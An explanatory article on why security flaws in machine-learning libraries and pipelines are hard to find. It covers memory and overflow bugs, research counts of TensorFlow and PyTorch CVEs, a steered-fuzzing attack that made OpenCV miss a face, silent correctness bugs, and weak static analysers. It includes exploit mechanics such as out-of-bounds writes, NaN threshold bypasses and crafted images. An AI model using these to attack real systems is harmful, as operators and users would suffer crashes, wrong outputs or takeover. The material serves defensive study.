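# Why security weaknesses in machine-learning libraries and pipelines are hard to find and fix at industrial scale

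## What is a machine-learning pipeline made of, and where does untrusted input enter it?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is a model, which consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. A model depends on other programs to gather the examples, convert them into numbers, run the arithmetic, save the weights to a file, read that file on another machine and pass requests to the model. Engineers call this chain of programs a pipeline. Much of it consists of shared libraries, mostly free and open-source, that many companies install unchanged.

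Like any software, a machine-learning pipeline can contain security flaws. An attacker can exploit them to crash a machine, change the answers it gives or run programs on it, even if the model itself is sound. This is different from attacking what a model has learned, for example with a doctored photograph that makes it mistake one object for another.

### One model, from collection to serving

Suppose an agricultural institute wants a model that takes a photograph of a leaf and writes a short diagnosis. It first needs pictures. Field staff take some, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) copies others from public sites, and a ready-made dataset comes from Hugging Face, a model hub (a site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets). The pictures arrive as JPEG and PNG files inside ZIP or tar archives, along with tables of labels.

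*Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things* (Toussaint and Ding, 2020) describes the basic steps from here. Engineers process and transform the raw data, train a model on it, evaluate the model, and then use it on new inputs, which is called inference. At the institute, a script unpacks the archives. A library such as Pillow or OpenCV decodes each picture into a grid of pixel values, and NumPy or pandas arranges the values and writes them to intermediate files.

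Training uses a framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or Keras, which is a library for building, training and running models. The institute downloads an existing model that handles both text and images, then adjusts the weights by training on its leaf pictures. Training needs far more computation than inference, as Toussaint and Ding point out, so it may run on several machines that exchange partial results over a network. The framework periodically saves the weights to disk so that a power cut does not destroy a week's work.

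When the model is good enough, the institute uploads the weights to the hub, with a configuration file that lists the number and kinds of layers in the model. Some models also include their own Python code. The weights can be in any of several file formats, including a long-standing one based on pickle, Python's own storage format. Pickle files can call functions when a program reads them.

A company that makes an app for farmers then downloads the files and loads them, rebuilding the model in memory from the stored bytes (deserialization). An inference server such as vLLM keeps the model loaded, takes requests from the network and returns answers. When a farmer photographs a leaf, the phone sends the picture to the server, which decodes it with an image library similar to the one the institute used at the start.

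User input can also return to the start of the chain as training data. Toussaint and Ding note that a model needs updates over time where conditions change. The obvious source of new training data is the photographs that farmers send in. If they are used, a file from a stranger's phone can reach the training machines as well as the server.

### What lies under one line of Python

People who build models write mostly short Python code, but very little of the work happens in Python. In PyTorch, for example, `torch.matmul(a, b)` multiplies two grids of numbers. The call first passes into C++, where the framework selects an operator kernel, the low-level routine that carries out one numerical operation, based on the type of the numbers and whether they are in ordinary memory or on a graphics processor (GPU). The C++ code checks that the two grids have compatible sizes and reserves memory for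 the result. On an NVIDIA GPU, it then calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for this kind of arithmetic, which goes through another NVIDIA library to the driver, which runs with high privileges inside the operating system.

The change of language matters for security because C++ doesn't check access to raw memory unless the programmer writes the check. Python checks every access to a list and stops with an error if a program tries to read the eleventh item of ten. If the programmer who wrote a kernel forgot to handle a grid of an unusual shape, the kernel can read or overwrite the memory next to the grid. The Python line that calls the kernel looks the same whether or not the kernel has this bug, so a reviewer who reads only the Python cannot see the problem.

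Frameworks also borrow parsers, the code that interprets the bytes of a file format. TensorFlow builds in C libraries for JPEG and PNG images, and OpenCV commonly relies on FFmpeg, a large collection of audio and video decoders. Browsers and media players used these libraries long before machine-learning frameworks did. A flaw in one of the libraries is also a flaw in any framework that includes a copy of it.

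### The entry points

Untrusted input means any bytes that someone outside the organisation could have chosen. In the leaf example they come in by five routes.

| What arrives | Who can choose its contents | What reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Data files (pictures, video, archives, tables) | Anyone who posts on a crawled site, uploads a dataset or uses the app | Unpackers, image and video decoders, table readers |
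| Model files | Whoever uploaded the model, or took over the uploader's account | The framework's loading code |
| Configuration files | The same uploader, and anyone able to edit the company's own settings | Loading code, training scripts, the inference server |
| Network messages | App users, and any machine that can reach the server or the training machines | The inference server, and the code by which machines exchange results |
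| Packages | The authors of every library the pipeline installs, and of the libraries those need in turn | The package installer, then Python itself |

Engineers expect attacks through some of these inputs but not others. They know that a request from the open internet may be hostile, but they tend to treat model files and configuration files as harmless, because one looks like a table of numbers and the other like a list of settings. Training machines often accept messages from each other without a password, because the designers assumed a closed network. In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face through its dataset processing, although datasets seem the most passive of these inputs. An attacker who controls a package doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the pipeline runs the package's code on purpose.

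### The vocabulary of security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. A damaged picture that crashes the institute's script is a nuisance. But if anyone with a phone can crash the app company's server by sending the same picture, the server has a vulnerability.

When somebody publicly reports a security flaw, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which contains a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much harm follows. The base score, which people normally quote, describes the flaw in general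 and doesn't account for whether a particular company runs the affected program on the open internet or on one researcher's laptop.

The worst common outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program with the permissions of the compromised process. On a training machine, those permissions often include access to the data, the model weights and the passwords for cloud storage.

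Two common methods of finding flaws are fuzzing and static analysis. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other failures. It suits image decoders well because a fuzzer can corrupt a valid image in millions of ways. Static analysis means searching the source code for flaws without running it, for instance by tracing whether a number from a file can set the size of a block of memory without being checked first.

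### What studies of industrial systems found

Software engineers have been describing the state of these pipelines for more than a decade, mainly because maintaining them is expensive. They seldom considered attackers, so most of the security consequences drawn here are inferences from their findings.

Most of this work starts from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google about technical debt, the later cost of a shortcut taken now. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. This was a rough figure based on experience. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, by Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), repeats the 95% and cites the Google paper for it. MLSystems Book Newsletter, which accompanies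 a textbook on the subject, holds that the ratio has, if anything, got worse.

Even as a rough figure, it matters for security because glue code belongs to no outside project. No community of users tests it, and a scanner that compares installed packages with the list of CVEs will miss it. It may also have no owner inside the company who audits it. Sculley and colleagues add that glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package and makes alternatives hard to try. This can also make a repaired version of that package hard to install, if the repair changes how the package behaves.

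The paper uses the term "pipeline jungle" for data preparation in which scrapes, joins and sampling steps pile up as people add sources, often with intermediate files between them. These files are of interest to an attacker because they may still hold bytes that a stranger chose, while the author of the next script has little reason to check what looks like the company's own data. Testing such a chain often takes costly end-to-end tests.

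Sculley and colleagues also describe undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Undeclared consumers arise where a model writes predictions to files or logs that lack access controls. After a break-in, the owners cannot identify or warn everyone who received tampered predictions.

Of the paper's findings, the one about configuration applies most directly to security. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, and the Google engineers saw colleagues treat configuration as an afterthought. A single line can switch off a protection, open a server to the network or point the loader at a different model. If only code changes are reviewed, an attacker can compromise the system more easily through its settings. The paper recommends that configurations go through full code review and be kept in a repository.

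Using several programming languages in one system often makes it harder to test effectively, and machine-learning frameworks combine Python, C++ and GPU code. Code from abandoned experiments also remains in production programs, where it can still run. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. No attacker was involved in that case, but developers also don't patch code they have forgotten about.

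The 2018 paper by Arpteg and colleagues describes 12 challenges drawn from seven projects outside the largest technology companies, at firms ranging from start-ups to multinationals. One project was a property-valuation system that several Swedish banks had used for more than ten years. A team of four built it, at first on a large collection of old data scripts running on assorted machines. In another project, a small team built models to detect card fraud and handed the results to a different department, which fitted them into the payment systems. Arrangements like these leave it unclear whether the people who understand the model's software or the people who run it should act on a security notice. Because the seven projects were picked to illustrate a range of problems, they can't be used to estimate how common any of those problems is.

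Arpteg and colleagues also note that to repeat an experiment, a team may have to record the exact versions of the hardware, the operating system and installed packages, the source code, the configuration, the training data and the model. A company needs much of the same information to tell whether a new CVE affects it. Reusing a model trained elsewhere adds another outside dependency to the list, and that model may change over time.

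Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 141 studies and concluded that no part of the field had a mature set of tools. Even in testing, by far the most popular topic, he found only prototypes and proposals with weak experimental support. Much of that research concerns whether a model answers correctly, not whether its image decoder is safe. He also examined an earlier review by Lwakatare and colleagues of 72 papers on large-scale systems in industry and counted only about five from software-engineering venues, so most of the people writing about running these systems at scale were not specialists in building software.

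All of this predates vLLM and the other servers built for large language models, and it explains where the habits came from better than it describes any company today. In the most recent survey, a July 2026 manuscript titled *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues searched four databases, reduced 1,351 results to 60 studies and sorted the problems they found into 31 types. Data problems appear in 45% of the studies, glue code in 30%, inadequate testing in 28%, configuration problems in 20% and undeclared consumers in 10%.

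These are shares of papers, not of companies or systems. They don't independently confirm the 2015 account, because the Google paper is one of the 60 and supplied many of the category names. Tukur and colleagues add a table that links the types of debt to 12 security concerns. It links undeclared consumers, configuration debt and glue code to weak control over who may use a system, and pipeline jungles and mixed languages to flaws that complexity hides. They built these links from the literature and by argument, so the links show plausible routes to harm but not how often anyone has used them.

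The least-discussed problems in the counts may be the most useful to know about. The same table links missed security patches to packages that a system no longer needs but still has installed, which only three of the 60 studies discuss, and to the use of several machine-learning libraries or versions side by side, which only two discuss. Tukur and colleagues warn that a low count does not mean low severity. In their hypothetical example of an unneeded package, a team replaces an old toolkit but leaves it on the production machines, and months later a scanner finds a critical flaw in it.

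## What kinds of exploitable bugs do machine-learning libraries contain?

Most exploitable bugs in machine-learning libraries are familiar programming mistakes. For example, a kernel may read past the end of a block of memory, or a program may multiply two sizes and get a number too large for the variable that should hold it. These mistakes are easy to make in a framework because its code constantly calculates sizes and positions, often from values supplied with the input or the model file. People who work on security seldom hear about the mistakes that only change a system's answers.

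### One memory error in numbers

Consider a kernel that looks up values by position. It receives two tensors (a tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions). One holds the data, and the other, the index tensor, lists the positions to fetch. The data here consists of four values of 4 bytes each, so it fills a buffer, or reserved block of memory, of 16 bytes. If the buffer starts at address 50,000, the values sit at 50,000, 50,004, 50,008 and 50,012, and the last byte is at 50,015. The kernel finds value number *i*, counting from zero, like this:

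address = 50,000 + 4 × *i*

An index of 2 gives the address 50,008, which is correct. An index of 1000 gives 54,000, which is 3,984 bytes past the end of the buffer. If the kernel doesn't check the index, the processor reads the four bytes at that address.

The result depends on whether the operating system has given that memory to the program. If it hasn't, the operating system kills the program with a segmentation fault, and anyone who can send the index to a server can crash it again each time it restarts. If it has, a kernel that reads from the address returns the four bytes stored there as its result, and these might be part of another user's request. A kernel that writes to the address is worse, because it overwrites whatever was there. An attacker who controls both the position and the value may be able to change an address that the program later jumps to, which is a classic route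 to arbitrary code execution.

The kernel can prevent all this by checking that 0 ≤ *i* < 4 for every index before the lookup. An index of 1000 fails the check, and the kernel returns an error. The lower bound is needed too, because an index of −1 would pass the upper bound and give the address 49,996, just before the buffer.

*Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a TensorFlow flaw that follows this pattern. The operation `QuantizeAndDequantizeV2` takes an argument called `axis`, which picks a dimension of the tensor, and −1 is a legitimate special value. The kernel checked `axis`, but it accepted every value below −1 as well as −1 itself. A value of −2 therefore passed, and the kernel accessed memory before the start of its buffer, which let an attacker read or write there.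 A reviewer could easily have missed the flaw because the code did check `axis`.

Other memory errors come from using memory at the wrong time. A program may use a block of memory after releasing it, or release the same block twice, and by then the block may hold data an attacker chose. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, list a TensorFlow flaw of this kind in the decoding of PNG images (CVE-2022-23584). They also show that an attacker could cause a crash with a crafted model file, because the code followed a null pointer, an address that points to nothing (CVE-2021-37689).

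### Sizes, types and zeros

An attacker can also make a kernel access memory out of bounds without using an index tensor. If a kernel adds a tensor of 100 values to one of 10 and loops 100 times without checking the smaller tensor's size, it reads 90 values past the end of that tensor. The code needs to check each tensor's shape (the length of each dimension), its rank (the number of dimensions), the type of its numbers and the range of their values. In CVE-2021-37676, another TensorFlow case from Lai and colleagues, the check was missing from shape inference, the code that works out how large a result will be before it is calculated.

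Integer overflow can defeat an existing size check. A signed 32-bit integer cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647. If a model file declares a grid of 65,536 by 65,537 values, the true product is 4,295,032,832, but a 32-bit multiplication typically keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which leaves 65,536. If that number is within the program's size limit, the program reserves room for 65,536 values and then starts writing more than four billion. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues found that TensorFlow developers had stored the number of elements in a tensor in a 32-bit integer, and that the fix was to use 64 bits. Converting a correct 64-bit integer to 32 bits can cause the same problem, as it did in CVE-2019-16778, a buffer overflow in TensorFlow.

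Kernels divide by many quantities that a model file or a caller can set, such as the number of examples in a batch or the step by which a filter moves across an image. The effect of dividing by zero depends on the type of number. On common processors, dividing an integer by zero crashes the program, so a single zero in one of these fields can take a server down.

With floating-point numbers, the format used for weights and most other data, the program keeps running and produces either infinity or not-a-number (NaN), a value for undefined results such as 0/0 or the square root of −1. Almost any arithmetic on NaN gives NaN, so one bad value can spread through a whole calculation. Comparisons are a bigger problem for security, because "greater than" and "less than" are both false when either side is NaN. If a bank blocks payments with a fraud score greater than 0.9, a payment with a score of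 NaN goes through.

Converting a number can also lose precision without producing a special value. The 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the conversion rounds it to 16,777,216. Two different inputs can therefore become identical.

### Text that runs and inputs that never finish

A program that runs text from an untrusted source as code can be exploited even if it is memory-safe. Python's `eval` function, for example, evaluates text as a Python expression. A developer might use it so that a configuration file can contain "224 * 2" in place of 448, but the same line would also run an expression that deletes files or sends a password to another machine. A small parser that accepts only numbers and a few operators avoids this problem. A related mistake is to paste a file name into an operating system command, because a carefully written name can add a second command.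 *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports on security advisories, the notices that projects publish about their flaws, for packages built around large language models. Code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 occurrences, while command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each.

Resource exhaustion means making a program use up its memory, disk space or time. A few bytes in a PNG file's header can declare a picture of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, that picture needs 10.8 gigabytes, or 43.2 gigabytes once a script converts each byte to a 4-byte number. A decoder that reserves the memory before checking the declared size can bring the machine to a halt. A memory leak works more slowly. If a server fails to release one megabyte after each request of a certain kind, 64,000 such requests will use up 64 gigabytes. Some text-search patterns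 also take vastly longer on a string crafted to slow them down. Limits on size, memory or time guard against these problems, but they are hard to set because legitimate machine-learning jobs are also enormous.

### What two large counts found

Shiri Harzevili et al. and Lai et al. tried to measure how common each class of bug is. Both teams searched the public histories of open-source projects for words that suggest a security fix, then read the results and sorted them by hand.

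In the 2023 study, researchers searched seven libraries and identified 683 vulnerabilities from 5,609 code changes. Lai and colleagues searched pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review) in five frameworks, kept the accepted ones, and added the official CVEs, which gave them 3,049 entries. Two of the researchers labelled the entries independently, agreed closely, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

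| | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | TensorFlow (250 flaws), NumPy (149), pandas (84), PyTorch (75), mlpack (46), SciPy (42), scikit-learn (37) | TensorFlow (2,154 flaws), OpenCV (563), PyTorch (217), Caffe (70), Keras (45) |
| Cut-off | September 2021 | January 2023 |
| Official CVEs | 36, all in TensorFlow | 443, of which 407 in TensorFlow |
| Largest classes | Memory management 33%, numeric 28.9%, buffers 14% | Control of resources 29.6%, checking of inputs and outputs 24.7%, wrong calculation 15.2% |
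| Largest root causes | Data types and tensor properties 31.4%, memory handling 30.4%, program logic 13.9% | The same groups serve as classes and root causes |
| Repairs | Added a check 22.6%, changed memory handling 19%, changed logic 16.8% | Under 10 lines 42.3%, 10 to 99 lines 47.4% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things. In the 2023 study, "memory management" covers leaks, null pointers, infinite loops and memory freed twice or used after being freed, while "buffers" covers out-of-bounds reads and writes, as in the worked example. Lai and colleagues put many problems of both kinds under "control of resources", along with missing checks on tensors. Their figures are also not quite consistent. In the text, they count 112 flaws in the control of parallel work, which would be under 4% of 3,049, but their chart shows 10.9% for that group. The smaller shares are best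 treated as rough.

The choice of libraries affects the results at least as much as the definitions do. An earlier version of the paper by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2022) counted 596 vulnerabilities in five libraries, of which 30.8% were numeric flaws and 30% were memory-management flaws. They then added mlpack and SciPy, which contributed 54 memory flaws and 14 numeric ones, and memory flaws became more common than numeric ones. NumPy alone accounts for 64 of the 133 memory leaks in the final count, because much of it is C code in which programmers must release memory themselves. TensorFlow accounts for 71% of the vulnerabilities in the seven-library sample.

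Also, probably not all of these flaws are vulnerabilities in the sense used here. For example, a leak that happens only once, when a program starts, is of no use to an attacker. Neither team tried to exploit the flaws, and Shiri Harzevili and colleagues chose not to rate their severity. The counts are better evidence of which security-relevant mistakes developers make than of what attackers can exploit.

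The studies do agree that missing checks are common. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues blame unchecked tensor or array properties for 73 of the 683 flaws, 42 of them in TensorFlow, and found that developers repaired 78 flaws by adding such a check. In Lai and colleagues' charts, the most frequent kinds of missing check on tensors and algorithm parameters add up to about 31% of all flaws. The more prominent figure in their paper, 97%, is the share among only the flaws they class as specific to deep learning, and many categories in that class are missing checks by definition.

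Nine in ten of the repairs that Lai and colleagues measured changed fewer than 100 lines, but a short repair can still be difficult. In one OpenCV case they describe, developers added a check to prevent a crash in an external library. The check slowed the program badly and could produce wrong results, so the developers had to reorganise the code.

Both samples leave out bugs that nobody had found or fixed, and fixes whose descriptions contained none of the search terms. Neither sample includes an inference server such as vLLM.

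### How the mix has changed

TensorFlow's total of CVEs rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023, and Lai and colleagues called the growth exponential. Later data suggest a burst instead. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities peaked in 2021, when TensorFlow accounted for 200 of 239, and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the gradual repair of flaws in core packages, although the number of affected packages kept rising. Many of the 2021 flaws were minor, with 102 in the lowest severity band.

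The burst probably reflects how hard people looked for flaws and how openly they published them. Lai and colleagues studied five frameworks, and only TensorFlow kept its own list of security advisories. PyTorch had a single CVE in their data, and Keras and Caffe had none, yet the researchers found 332 flaws in the three. A company that chose its framework by comparing CVE totals in 2022 would mostly have been marking TensorFlow down for keeping the best records.

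More recent counts cover a wider range of software. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) examined 529 CVEs in the software around large language models. Training frameworks had 67 of them (12.7%), mainly memory corruption and poor resource management, which is consistent with the older studies. Front ends and applications had 210 (39.7%). Many of these programs are web services or tools that pass text between components, which fits the 2026 advisory study's finding that injection was the most common weakness. That study concludes that the weaknesses follow the trends of conventional software.

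So the shift towards injection comes at least partly from new programs being added to the count, and it doesn't show that the kernels have become safe. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to adapt old bug reports into new tests and found 48 previously unknown crashes: 25 in PyTorch, 19 in MindSpore (a framework from Huawei) and 4 in TensorFlow. They also found 31 bugs in PyTorch that caused no crash.

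### The face that OpenCV could not see

Crashing a system is of little use to an attacker who wants it to keep running and give the wrong answer. Stevens, Hong and colleagues at the University of Maryland investigated in *Summoning Demons* (2017) whether such an attacker could exploit bugs in the software instead of weaknesses in what the model had learned. They assumed that the attacker can read the source code, as anyone can with open-source libraries, and controls some of the inputs but cannot stop other people from supplying theirs.

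In a typical learning system, feature extraction, which turns a file into numbers, is the only part that handles outside data, so every attack has to enter there. A flaw in it can have any effect up to arbitrary code execution. In prediction, a NaN, an overflow or lost precision can change a label. In training, faults can spoil the model if they occur in the cost function, which measures how wrong the current model is, or in the minimisation algorithm, which adjusts the model to reduce that cost. If the cost is always NaN, training may never reach its stopping condition. Storing a finished model in a less precise number type can change its later answers. In clustering, where a program groups similar items without labels, numerical faults can put items in the wrong group.

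The researchers next needed a way to find such bugs automatically. An ordinary fuzzer detects crashes, so it misses bugs that only produce a wrong answer. The researchers therefore made the program crash when it gave a wrong answer, a method they call steered fuzzing. They used American Fuzzy Lop, which repeatedly alters its inputs and favours those that reach new parts of the code, to test OpenCV's face detection in four steps.

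1. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV correctly found a face.
2. Around the code that reads the image, they added a handler that catches real crashes and ends the program normally, so that the fuzzer ignores files that merely break the decoder.
3. After the face detection, they added a few lines that crash the program on purpose if it has found no face.
4. They let the fuzzer alter the photograph until it got a crash, which could now only mean that OpenCV had missed the face.

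It took 10.1 million mutations to produce a picture that still plainly showed a face in Google Photos but that OpenCV decoded incorrectly, passing a garbled image to the face detector. The method worked in all five trials. Because the fault is in the decoding, the attack doesn't depend on the learned model, and retraining the detector on more faces would not fix the decoder.

The team found seven bugs in all. Malheur, in the table below, is a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour. It relies on libarchive, a widely used library for unpacking archives.

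| Where | Fault | Effect | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when releasing an image matrix | Arbitrary code execution | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when releasing an image matrix | Crash | CVE-2016-1517 |
| OpenCV | Incorrect decoding of some valid JPEG files | Missed faces | None |
| libarchive | Memory corruption from a damaged archive | Arbitrary code execution | CVE-2016-1541 |
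| Malheur | Write outside a buffer | Wrong grouping | None |
| Malheur | Precision lost in a conversion | None that the team could produce | None |
| scikit-learn | Precision lost in a conversion | Wrong predictions | None |

The out-of-bounds write in Malheur shows that a software bug can let attackers do more than the usual attacks on models allow. One damaged archive could overwrite the numbers Malheur held in memory for other people's samples, so an attacker could change the grouping of files they had never touched. However, for the demonstration the researchers had switched off address randomisation, a standard defence that loads programs at unpredictable places in memory. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get around it.

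The scikit-learn bug is less convincing as an attack. The researchers found it by reading the code, because their fuzzer did not work with Python. Triggering it required arrays that mixed very large integers with floating-point numbers in a particular way, and the researchers' own test program supplied those arrays. Whether an outsider could get such an array into a real system depends on the code that prepares the data.

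The paper also examines a simple defence, which is to open every image with the Python Imaging Library first and discard any that fail to load. Only 7 of the 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV passed this filter, or 0.22% (the paper prints 0.0022%, apparently from adding a percent sign to the fraction). But the filter did not block the altered face image, which was a correctly formatted JPEG.

When the team reported its seven bugs, the three that allowed code execution or a crash received CVEs. The four that only changed the program's output did not, even though one of them, in Malheur, corrupted memory. Malheur's maintainer fixed that error, but maintainers marked some of the other three WONTFIX, meaning they did not intend to act on the report. This evidence dates from 2016 and covers only a handful of projects, but it identifies a real gap in how such bugs are handled.

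### Why silent failures fall outside security work

A silent failure gives nobody a reason to call the security team. Unlike a crash, a wrong number produces no error message and doesn't stop the server. It looks like any other number, and people expect models to be wrong some of the time. If the leaf app from the previous section starts to misdiagnose certain photographs, its engineers will probably suspect the training data long before the JPEG decoder.

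Defining a correct answer in general is also hard. Testers call a rule for telling right from wrong output an oracle. "The program must not crash" is an oracle that works for every function, but silent bugs have no equivalent. Zhang and colleagues describe a real PyTorch bug in which multiplying *a* by *b* gave a different result from multiplying *b* by *a*. A test for that is easy to write, but when their tool applied the same test to the remainder function, it raised a false alarm, because 7 divided by 3 and 3 divided by 7 should leave different remainders.

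Bugs that produce wrong answers are also hard to score for severity, because a CVSS score depends on what an attacker gains, and that depends on the application. A small error in a face detector might misplace a box in a photo album or open a door in an office building. The library's maintainers cannot know how the detector will be used, so they have some reason to file the report as an ordinary bug. But without a CVE, the scanners that companies use to find vulnerable packages have nothing to match, and users get no warning that the update fixing the bug matters more than others.

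A substantial share of framework bugs are silent, meaning that they cause incorrect behaviour without a crash. In a sample of 1,000 repaired bugs from four frameworks, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, found that 51.4% caused a crash and 24.3% were silent. Even among the 683 flaws that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues selected with security keywords, 152 showed up as unexpected results. Of the 31 silent bugs that Zhang and colleagues found in PyTorch, 23 had been there for more than three years. Not all of the 31 were serious, since seven were misleading messages, only four were plainly wrong outputs and one was a wrong gradient (the quantity used to adjust the weights during training).

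Newer layers of software have added places where silent bugs can occur. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, translates a model's Python code into faster code for a particular processor, and programs such as vLLM use it. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), the compiler had produced a model that gave wrong outputs without any error, almost as many as reported compiler crashes. One such bug kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

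Li and colleagues then studied 116 of these bugs in detail. The largest group, about a fifth, involved operations that overwrite their input. Suppose a program has a grid of numbers and a second name for the grid's first row that refers to the same memory. If the program doubles the row in place, the grid changes too. If the compiler doesn't account for the shared memory, the compiled code may keep using the grid's old values. Other bugs came from unusual parameters, extreme values, or reusing compiled code after the conditions it was compiled for had changed.

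Training on many machines can introduce silent bugs because the machines must combine partial results in the right order and at the right scale. *TTrace* (2025) describes 11 such bugs from the history of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models, and three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. In some, an operation received outdated or wrongly scaled numbers, and in others the wrong group of processors exchanged results. Training still finishes, but the model may be less accurate than it should be. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that checks PyTorch models before training. It examined 27 real silent bugs from two collections and found 21 that the tool could not detect, which were in the training loop, the data preparation, the communication between machines or the framework itself.

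None of this recent work involves an attacker, so it can't show how many silent bugs are vulnerabilities. A useful test is whether an outsider can choose when the bug takes effect. A scaling error that affects every training run wastes the owner's money but gives an outsider no control. A compiler bug that appears only for extreme input values is more worrying, because a user of the finished system may be able to send those values. The altered face photograph clearly belongs in this second category. For most of the bugs in these collections, nobody has published an attempt to apply this test.

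## Why do fuzzers and static analysers miss many of these bugs?

A fuzzer finds a kernel bug only if its input passes the framework's checks, contains one of the rare values that trigger the bug, and causes a failure the fuzzer can detect. Most random inputs fail these checks. Static analysers don't need inputs, but they have to detect that a check is missing in code full of framework-specific functions and macros. Newer fuzzers nearly always produce valid inputs, but detecting wrong numerical results remains much harder.

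### What it takes to reach a kernel

Suppose a fuzzer tests convolution, an operation that slides a small filter across an image. It has to write a Python call with the right number of arguments, each of an accepted type, and the arguments have to fit together. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, give the rule for one dimension:

output size = (input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter size − 1) − 1) / stride + 1

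Padding is the number of extra values added at each edge, dilation is the spacing between the filter's elements, and stride is the step by which the filter moves. With all three set to 1, an input of size 128 and a filter of size 5 give an output of size 126. A filter of size 200 would give a negative output size, so the call fails before any kernel runs.

Documentation leaves out some of these rules. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a TensorFlow function that multiplies batches of matrices. The last dimension of one input must equal the second-last dimension of the other. The documentation doesn't mention this, and a tool that doesn't account for it generates mostly invalid inputs.

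The fuzzer also has to run the call on the right device. If it runs the call on a CPU, it will miss a bug in the GPU version of the kernel.

The number of possible calls is also enormous. For example, testing every combination of just ten values for each of an operator's six arguments would take a million calls. At 100 calls a second, that is nearly three hours, and doing the same for the 1,669 kernels PyTorch had in one 2022 count would take more than six months. Ten values is very few, since a single 64-bit integer has about 18 billion billion possible values.

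Random choices waste most of that time. Suppose a fuzzer tests matrix multiplication and picks each input's data type from 12 options, its number of dimensions from 4 and the length of each dimension from 16. Both inputs have the required two dimensions in 1 case in 16, their types match in 1 in 12, and their inner lengths match in 1 in 16. Only about one call in 3,072 reaches the multiplication.

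Even a valid call usually doesn't trigger the bug. Li, Lu and colleagues found a PyTorch flaw by using a stride of 200 on an input of 10 by 40,000 by 2. PyTorch accepts those values, but few people would think of testing them. The values made the number of elements too large for a 32-bit integer, so the kernel wrote outside its buffer.

Other bugs appear only when an input breaks exactly one rule, the one the code fails to check. A fuzzer that generates only valid inputs will miss these bugs, and one that ignores the rules will rarely produce an input that reaches the kernel.

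### Five static analysers and 410 known flaws

Static analysis avoids this search by reading the code. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested five open-source analysers using 410 past fixes: 245 from TensorFlow, 60 from MXNet, 58 from PyTorch and 47 from mlpack. They ran the analysers on the files from before each fix, then checked by hand whether any warning matched the flaw.

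| Analyser | How it searches | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | Matches function names against a list of risky C and C++ functions | 5 |
| RATS | Matches names in the same way | 3 |
| Cppcheck | Looks for risky constructions, with a limited analysis of the order in which code runs | 0 |
| Infer | Follows values from one function to another | 0 |
| Clang static analyser | Applies a set of predefined rules and follows values through the code | 0 |

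Flawfinder and RATS found two of the same flaws, so the combined total is six, or about 1.5% of the 410 flaws. (The paper also gives totals of five and four, and its abstract says 0.01% instead of about 1.2%.) Clang's analyser produced the most warnings, 270, but none matched any of the 410 flaws.

Even the total of six may be too high. In one TensorFlow file, Flawfinder warned that a function called `StrCat` might overflow a buffer when joining pieces of text. The fix left `StrCat` in place and raised a number on the same line to give the program a bigger stack (the memory that holds a function's temporary data). The researchers counted this as a detection, but the warning described a different problem.

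They cite an earlier study of ordinary software in which static analysers found 20% to 53% of known flaws. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 410 fixes include logical and performance defects, and the researchers had set three of the analysers to report only warnings closely tied to security. They also tested version 14 of Clang's analyser, so the result is weak evidence about current tools.

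One reason the analysers missed bugs is that they had no information about the libraries' own functions. For example, TensorFlow must call one of its own functions to release memory after decoding a PNG image. If the image was damaged, a macro (a shorthand that the compiler expands into longer code) made the decoding function exit early and skip that call, so memory leaked. Cppcheck missed the leak because it had no record of the release function and its analysis was too simple to follow the early exit.

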